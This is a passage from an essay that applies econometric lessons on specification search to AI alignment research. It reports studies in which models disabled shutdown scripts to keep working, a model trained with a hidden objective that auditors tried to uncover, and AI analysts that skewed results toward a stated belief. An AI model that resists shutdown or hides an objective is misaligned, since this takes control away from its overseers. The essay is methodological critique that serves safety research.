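| Adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, a better record oddly produces a shorter horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make it shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and because no tasks are longer than 30 hours, there is little data on long tasks to correct it.

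The fourth row excludes the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Opus 4.6 did especially well on five public tasks about AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the difference mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain. METR times skilled people on many of its tasks and has experts guess the lengths of the rest. About 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably rank there partly because someone overestimated their lengths, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR couldn't rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

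METR's confidence interval accounts for more sources of uncertainty than most. It comes from repeatedly resampling the groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts, so it reflects how the estimate might have differed with other tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the estimate of 12 hours literally. The post from March found that most reasonable alternative analyses give estimates inside the interval, though the lowest figure in the table is only just inside it.

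That is reassuring, but nearly all the alternatives reduce the 50% horizon, which is some reason to believe it is below 12 hours. The published interval does not reflect this, as it extends much further above 12 hours than below.

### What a longer horizon means

The number's name also misleads people. One of the original study's main authors wrote in a January 2026 post (METR, 2026) that many readers overstate the number's precision, and that it does not measure how long an AI system can work independently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most paid work. The people METR times also know less about each task than an employee who does such work every day.

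Critics think this undermines the forecasts that others build on the measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the best models of 2025 were. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the trend implies. These objections count more against the claim that a 12-hour horizon means 12 hours of an employee's work than against the claim that models have improved quickly, because a fixed set of unrealistic tasks can still show improvement.

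Newer models have made the measure harder to use. METR now warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In September 2026, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would greatly accelerate AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

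METR also published an investigation of Anthropic on 5 November, which used a different measure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models. METR judged that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It warned that the index covers only tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Stating a range wider than the confidence interval is close to what Leamer meant by adding M to S. But readers can't check the judgement behind the wider range, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

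### When a rough number is enough

Many alignment studies aim to show that something can happen, which Mayne distinguishes from measuring how often it happens. One well-documented case is enough to show that a threat is worth worrying about, but we need a rate to decide how much effort it deserves. On this view, the difference between 6% and 20% matters little to the main finding about insecure code, which was that such narrow training could make a model broadly misaligned.

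The argument holds for fragile rates but not for poor construct validity. If the assistant in the tax scenario did not know that the donation was fictitious, its answer is not deception, however many times the result is repeated.

Another reply, which Gupta and colleagues raise against their own position, is that waiting for strong evidence may be dangerous. Companies and governments used demands for more evidence to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent, and a missed warning about an AI system could do far more harm than a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues accept that simple evidence of a behaviour can justify monitoring, outside testing and further research. They object to researchers who describe uncertain evidence as settled, because this can draw effort away from real problems and damage the field's credibility.

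Mayne also considers the defence that frightening demonstrations attract money and talent even if they exaggerate. He expects them to bring in more resources than they misdirect. But he thinks the exaggeration damages trust over time and makes it harder to tell whether anyone is reducing the risk.

How precise a rate needs to be depends on how it will be used. Suppose a company investigates any model with a misalignment rate above 1%. The model trained on unpopular tastes exceeds that under every scoring method in the table, so the company would investigate it whichever method it used. If the company instead released only models with a rate below 5%, the outcome could depend on the choice of judge. With boundary scores excluded, the model would pass with GPT-4o mini as the judge, at 3.72%, and fail with GPT-5 mini judging the same answers, at 8.02%.

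## Which of the economists' repairs carry over to alignment research

A company that releases only models with a misalignment rate below 5% has to decide which judge's measurement of that rate to rely on. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, compare this kind of problem with the one economists faced when computing became cheap and they could try thousands of regressions. Researchers with AI models can now produce thousands of measurements of the same concept, so the specification search moves from the choice of regression to the choice of measurement. But Dell and Rambachan are writing for economists. Hardly anyone has tried the economists' repairs in alignment research, so we mostly have to infer how well each one transfers from how it works.

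### Experiments and the shutdown dispute

Experiments carry over best, because a researcher can give the same model different instructions and start it fresh each time. A dispute over whether AI models resist shutdown shows how much this helps.

In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on. The resulting paper, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covers thirteen models. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

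That could be a sign of self-preservation. But the models also had instructions to solve the problems, and a shutdown would have stopped them. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested this rival explanation by changing the instructions. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version of a similar environment:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
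|---|---|
| Maths task, with a shutdown notice at the third problem | 7% |
| Same, with advance warning that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Same, with a statement that this overrides all other instructions | 100% |
| Same, with a statement that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. A run in which the model looked at a file first and then complied counted as a failure, so the 93% of runs in which Gemini failed to comply were not all necessarily sabotage. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

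This is close to seeing the same plot of land with and without fertilizer, because every run started from an identical copy of the model. The runs still differ by chance, but 1,000 runs without a failure imply a true failure rate below about 0.3%, at least for that wording and environment.

The bottom row best separates the two explanations. A model that resisted shutdown to survive would still have a reason to resist after finishing the task, whereas one that resisted only to finish the task would not. The clearer instructions instead test whether the model gives way when the user insists, and a model with a mild preference for survival could still obey a clear order. The Google DeepMind team accepted this and concluded that the environment has too many confounders to provide much evidence about self-preservation. They thought it was better evidence of the risk of accidents from ambiguous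 instructions.

One of the Palisade researchers replied that they agreed about the cause. They had also attributed the resistance mainly to a drive to complete the task, and had never claimed a general survival motive. But they disputed that clear instructions always solve the problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the instructions clarified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when they gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found that they worked less well than the prompts Rajamanoharan and Nanda had written. The two teams' instructions had much the same meaning but produced different rates, so the wording is a choice of specification, and running one wording a thousand times doesn't show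 how much the result depends on that choice.

The same Palisade researcher raised a concern similar to Leamer's. With enough searching, someone can probably find a prompt that produces almost any behaviour, so readers should want to know how many prompts the researchers tried. They tried about two, but most readers had no way of knowing that. If the first worrying result had come after two thousand attempts, it would still have shown that the behaviour can occur, but would have suggested that it is rare.

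Another critic, commenting on the DeepMind post, thought "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis because the model reasons that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. The critic found this reasoning worrying because avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, and a clear instruction overrides the reasoning in one case without removing it. A reply from the DeepMind side distinguished this narrow reasoning about one task from a general tendency to avoid shutdown, for which the experiment gave no evidence. More runs of the same experiment would not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the same results and differ over how later models will behave in longer tasks.

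Alignment experiments are at least faster to rerun than Tennessee's class-size trial, which nobody could repeat in a week. In December 2025, a participant in a sprint organized by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, set out to rebuild Palisade's experiment from start to finish as a one-week project.

### What randomization leaves in place

Randomizing the instructions removes confounding between the groups of runs, but it doesn't show that "shutdown resistance" is the right name for the behaviour or that the behaviour would occur outside the test.

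Gemini's written reasoning raises doubts on both counts. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a language model to classify the reasoning just after the shutdown notice. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, the reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real puzzle. It did so in 89% of the smaller number of failures that occurred despite the advance warning. A model that treats the shutdown as a trick question may be trying to solve the puzzle its user has set. Random assignment can't remove this problem, because the model may interpret the notice this way whichever instructions it gets.

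*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that resisting shutdown in this test caused no significant harm. A model might behave differently if resisting did cause significant harm, and the 1,000 runs didn't test that. As with the fertilizer trial in the wet years, a tiny sampling error doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other conditions.

Researchers can reduce that uncertainty by varying the environment as well as the instructions, if they then treat environments as the unit of analysis. Suppose they write 20 environments, and clearer instructions reduce resistance by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across environments. The standard error is about 15 / √20, or 3.4 points, and more runs in each environment would barely reduce it. The estimate still applies only to environments like those 20, all of which are tests.

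### Checking methods against a planted flaw

LaLonde tested econometric methods by comparing their estimates with the result of a randomized trial. Alignment researchers can run a similar test by training a known flaw into a model and asking other people to find it.

In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether investigators could find an objective deliberately trained into a model. They trained the model to do whatever it expected an automated grader to prefer, even odd things such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers.

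This is a real test of auditing, but researchers made both the problem and the answer. The methods LaLonde tested had to deal with naturally occurring differences between the trainees and the people in the surveys. The auditing exercise is closer to Hoover and Perez's simulations, where the right variables were always on the list.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers typically plant a single objective using training data written for the purpose, so it may leave clearer traces than a habit that developed gradually from millions of rewards. Auditors who know they are in an exercise also know there is something to find. But planted flaws could be harder to find if researchers train the model to hide them more carefully than it would hide a natural flaw. Without natural flaws for comparison, nobody can tell how well success at finding planted flaws predicts success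 at finding natural ones.

Exercises of this kind also need some models with no planted flaw, to measure how often auditors raise false alarms. Suppose auditors find 75% of planted flaws but also report a flaw in 20% of sound models. If one model in ten has a serious flaw, then out of 1,000 models they will correctly flag 75 of the 100 flawed ones and wrongly flag 180 of the 900 sound ones, so only 29% of the models they flag are flawed. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test by giving the deception probes answers that were false but honest.

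A closer match to LaLonde would be a flaw that arose in ordinary training and the developer later discovered by other means. Auditors could examine the old version of the model without knowing what the developer had found. This depends on developers keeping old versions and giving outsiders access to them. One such case would also be a weak basis for general conclusions. Imbens and Xu found that the famous success with LaLonde's data was an outlier.

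### Correcting a judge with human labels

Dell and Rambachan's main recommendation is easier to apply. A researcher who uses an AI judge on a large set of answers should also have people label a random subset, called a validation sample. The researcher uses this sample to measure the judge's errors and correct the overall result. The correction works even if the judge is badly biased.

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 answers and calls 8% of them misaligned. People then label 500 of the answers, chosen at random and without seeing the judge's verdicts:

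| | Judge says misaligned | Judge says fine |
|---|---|---|
| People say misaligned | 28 | 2 |
| People say fine | 17 | 453 |

In this sample the judge made 17 false alarms and missed two misaligned answers, so its rate was too high by 15 / 500, or 3 percentage points. The formula is

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample,

where a label is 1 for misaligned and 0 for fine. Here that gives 8% − 3% = 5%.

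The human labels alone give a rate of 30/500, or 6%. The corrected rate is lower because the judge called 9% of the sample misaligned but 8% of the full set, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly too many bad answers. The corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.86 percentage points, compared with 1.06 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, the researcher would need about 760 human labels to get the same precision.

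The uncorrected 8% has a standard error of 0.27 points and an interval from about 7.5% to 8.5%, well above 5%. The corrected interval is much wider, from about 3.3% to 6.7%, because it includes the uncertainty about the judge's bias. In Leamer's terms, the validation sample turns part of the misspecification uncertainty into sampling uncertainty, which more labels can reduce. Economists can rarely do this, because they can rarely observe a regression's bias on a random subset of their data.

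Such a correction would help the company with the 5% limit, on which GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini disagreed. After correction against the same human labels, both judges would estimate the rate the human labelers would have found if they had read everything, so the choice of judge would affect only how precise the estimate is. The company might still be unable to decide, since an interval from 3.3% to 6.7% includes the limit.

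Many studies already report how often the judge agrees with people, but reporting agreement doesn't correct the judge's estimate. In the example, the judge and the people agree on 481 of 500 answers, or 96%, but the misalignment rate is 8% by the judge's labels and 5% after correction. When misalignment is rare, a few errors in one direction are enough to distort the rate badly.

The sample also has to be random. If people check only the answers the judge flagged, they will never see the misaligned ones it missed. In the example, 2 of the 455 unflagged answers that people checked were misaligned. If that proportion holds for all 9,200 unflagged answers, the judge missed about 40. Dell and Rambachan similarly warn economists against labelling only texts that contain certain keywords. Researchers can instead label rare or difficult cases more often, provided that every answer has a known chance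 of selection. If people label half of the flagged answers and a twentieth of the rest, each labelled answer counts twice if it was flagged and twenty times if it was not.

Comparing several AI judges is a poor substitute for human labels. The judges tend to make the same errors because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. Dell and Rambachan cite evidence that more capable models make more similar errors. Averaging the judges' answers doesn't remove the errors they share. Without a validation sample, researchers can also try different judges and instructions until they get the result they want. Dell and Rambachan cite a team led by Joachim Baumann that repeated annotation tasks from 21 published studies. By rewording the prompt a few times, the team could make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant.

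A validation sample can only correct the judge towards the human labels, so it can't fix a bad definition. In DeceptionBench's tax scenario, the corrected judge would repeat the human raters' mistake. Dell and Rambachan distinguish construct validity, which concerns the definition, from observational validity, which concerns the judge's errors in applying it. The labels must also be good, since a sample with arbitrary errors of its own can't reveal the judge's errors. Dell and Rambachan suggest that a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question if the judge is reasonably accurate.

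The correction for one model may not apply to another. A judge that raises too many false alarms about one model because its style is blunt may miss another model's evasions because they are polite. Dell and Rambachan discuss the same difficulty with satellite measures of poverty that researchers check in one country and use in another. In alignment research, comparing two models therefore seems to require a separate random sample of answers from each.

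### Thousands of analyses for a few dollars each

AI agents can now also do the analysis, so a specification search takes far less work. Three studies from 2026 measured what happens when many agents analyse the same data.

Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets by agents built on four language models. They gave every agent a hypothesis and told it exactly which quantity to estimate, but varied the prompt from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged p-hacking. A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and passed 3,303 of them. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most eager prompts, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with the two prompts that asked for confirmation and just over a fifth of the others,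 which narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible, without asking the agent to look for support, made only a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found a larger effect from beliefs alone. It used data that 42 human teams with a stated view on immigration had already analysed to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Teams that favoured immigration had reported more positive effects than teams that opposed it, with an average gap of 0.028. Miao and colleagues gave each agent one of these two beliefs in a short paragraph and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between the human teams.

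The difference between the two studies may come from how much searching the agents did. In the immigration study, each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results, and then chose one of the hundred to report. The two groups of agents had nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap between them grew in each later round and grew again when they chose what to report. One agent accepted a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while another attributed a very similar estimate to differences between countries and added more controls.

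As a further test, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that the true effect was zero. The two groups still reported different effects, with a gap of 0.008. An analyst would have had trouble spotting anything wrong from the final reports alone. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, which covered four research questions. Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports, and a majority of the experts passed 78% of those. But the experts often disagreed with each other, so a pass may not mean much.

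The same agents can show readers what results a search could have found. Miao and colleagues recorded every specification the agents tried, kept the 4,392 that passed review, and used them to calculate what they call an m-value. This is twice the share of analyses with a result at least as high as the reported one, or at least as low, whichever share is smaller. If 20 of 1,000 analyses give an estimate at least as high as the published one, the m-value is 0.04. Unlike a p-value, an m-value holds the data fixed and varies the analysis.

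If the human teams had picked their specifications at random from this set, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% of all their results did, and 40% of the statistically significant ones. The middle 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, so the choice of analysis mattered more than sampling error. The whole set cost about $100.

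Miao and colleagues take the excess of extreme results as a sign of selective reporting. But the human teams may also have known something the agents did not, since about a fifth of the human specifications used methods that never appeared in the agents' set. A small m-value also doesn't mean a result is wrong. If only 2 of 100 agents think of controlling for sunlight, their correct fertilizer coefficient of 2 has an m-value of 0.04, while the other agents' biased estimate of 3 looks typical. The m-value has the same weakness as Sala-i-Martin's growth regressions, because it depends on which specifications are in the set.

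Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, found the same kind of gap in the methods agents think of. They had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trends in a stock-market fund, following the design of the earlier human study in finance. All 150 fitted a trend line by ordinary regression, and none used the method that 58% of the human teams had chosen, although the wording of the task may have encouraged this. The agents' choices also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, every agent built on Anthropic's Opus chose one statistic, and 87% of those built on Sonnet chose another.

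Much of the disagreement came from single choices. Agents who measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6% a year, while agents who counted shares found that it fell by almost 5%. That choice explained 95% of the variation in their volume estimates.

Gao and Xiao then had other agents write peer reviews. After reading them, 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, but the spread of estimates barely changed. The agents then saw the five highest-rated papers, and the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure. This was mostly imitation. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, and neither group gave an analytical reason. The human teams in finance also converged after seeing the top-rated papers, and this result makes it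 more likely that some of them were copying too. An alignment team that lets several AI judges or analysts see each other's conclusions should not treat their later agreement as confirmation.

In their second study, Gao and Xiao gave the agents separate tasks. One agent listed the choices that a published paper could have made differently. Before anyone had seen an estimate, another graded them for validity and picked the appropriate significance test. Others ran the combinations that passed and checked the code. The system reproduced every original estimate in ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. Depending on the paper, between 0% and 78% of the valid specifications kept both the published sign and statistical significance. Five of the papers included an explicit claim of robustness that their own data did not support.

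Like other such counts, these shares weight each specification equally, however similar it is to the others, and they depend on a judgment about which specifications are valid, made here by an AI. The papers were also not a single random sample. But the procedure fixes the list of acceptable specifications before the results are known, which solves a problem that human critics of Ehrlich and Leamer left unsolved. An alignment researcher could likewise fix the acceptable choices of questions, judge and cutoff before calculating a misalignment rate.

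Human decisions still seem to help. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of organizing AI-run social science studies. When the agents did everything, 72% of 100 studies had a critical failure. The rate was 16% when fixed code handled the data and the estimation, and people had to approve the research question, the design and the decision to publish. Some of the improvement may come from people stopping bad studies rather than from the agents producing better ones. Even with these controls, 35% of the studies lacked a credible design for their causal claim.

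### When the search is the research

Some alignment research is now a specification search by design. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes agents that look for ways to train a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy, out of a language model. The agents propose training methods and data, test the trained model on public safety benchmarks and try again. Chen and colleagues did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where others had already tried similar systems. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes agents that work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as political bias.

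Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. If the original model scored 60 out of 100, closing 85% of the gap would raise its score to 94, and closing 20% would raise it to 68.

The method that scores best on a benchmark will look better than it is, as the highest of twenty estimates of an effect would. If an agent tries 100 equally good methods, and chance moves each score independently with a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 5 points above the true value. The gap is smaller when the methods resemble each other, but a long search can also raise the score by finding methods that suit the benchmark's particular questions.

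Chen and colleagues therefore tested the best methods on material that the agents had not used in their search. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the study with a narrower title, describes three such tests across ten kinds of failure. The first used a separate benchmark for the same failure. The second used Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long conversations in which someone tries to provoke bad behaviour. In the third, the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents worked on. The improvements carried over in all three tests.

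This is much better than a typical economics paper of 1983, which had no fresh data. If the agents' gains had come only from luck or the quirks of one set of questions, they should mostly have disappeared on another set. The tests are less likely to detect errors that all the measures share. If two benchmarks and Petri all reward a model for sounding candid, a method that teaches it to sound candid will pass all three. The held-out benchmark is like the forecasting check in econometrics, which catches overfitting but not an omitted variable.

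Unlike the final scores, a full log of the attempts would show readers how many methods the agents tried and whether anyone looked at the held-out results before choosing which method to call the best. Readers could use the number of methods, with something like Lovell's rule, to judge how far the winning score is likely to overstate the improvement. If someone did look at the held-out results before choosing, the held-out tests became part of the search.

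The failed attempts would be useful too. If the researchers ran the held-out tests on a random sample of all the methods, readers could see whether higher benchmark scores went with better held-out behaviour across the whole range. A relationship that holds among average methods but disappears among the top scorers would suggest that the agents had begun to exploit the benchmark. The log also matters for comparisons with human researchers, because an agent that tested three hundred ideas may outscore a person who tested three even if their ideas were equally good. A log of automated attempts is more useful than the list of 300 regressions that Leamer objected to, because anyone with the code can rerun the whole search on a benchmark whose answers are pure noise and see what it still appears to find.

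Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already exist. They contrast these failures with problems that are hard to score, such as supervising a model on tasks that people cannot check. Economists were similarly tempted to study whatever had a good natural experiment. If automated research concentrates on failures with a benchmark, it may make fast progress on those while neglecting the others.

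### Where the comparison breaks down

Economists were able to argue about LaLonde's data for almost forty years because the data stayed the same. AI companies replace their models within months and, as Dell and Rambachan note, often withdraw the old ones. A critic who doubts a result about a withdrawn model can't rerun the experiment, and a result that survives every check may describe a model nobody uses any more. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model and rerun the experiment, but a finding about a small Llama model may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

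Models also differ from plots of land in that they can learn from the research about them. Bertran and colleagues found in trial runs that some agents recalled the published result of a well-known study instead of analysing the data they were given. Similarly, a public benchmark or a planted-flaw exercise can end up in the training data of the next model, which may then do well on the test without behaving better elsewhere. Safety tests may therefore need regular replacement, whereas a test of econometric methods doesn't become easier with age.

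Access is a more serious limit. Anyone could download the state murder rates and check Leamer's bounds, but few outsiders can inspect a leading commercial model's internals or training data. In the auditing exercise, the only team that missed the planted objective was the one that could only ask the model questions, which suggests that access matters. Even METR, which had better access to Anthropic, could not publish much of its evidence.

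Developers also grade their own systems. Chen and colleagues worked in an Anthropic programme and used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic announced the comparison with human researchers. This doesn't mean the figures are wrong. But economists worried that their own preferences could bias their results even when only a publication was at stake, and an AI company may have more at stake, such as a product launch that depends on the score.

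An outside organization could hold the final test and keep its questions secret. The developer would submit one model and get one score. If the developer could submit a hundred versions and release the one that scored best, it would be using the secret test to select a model, as it can with any other benchmark.
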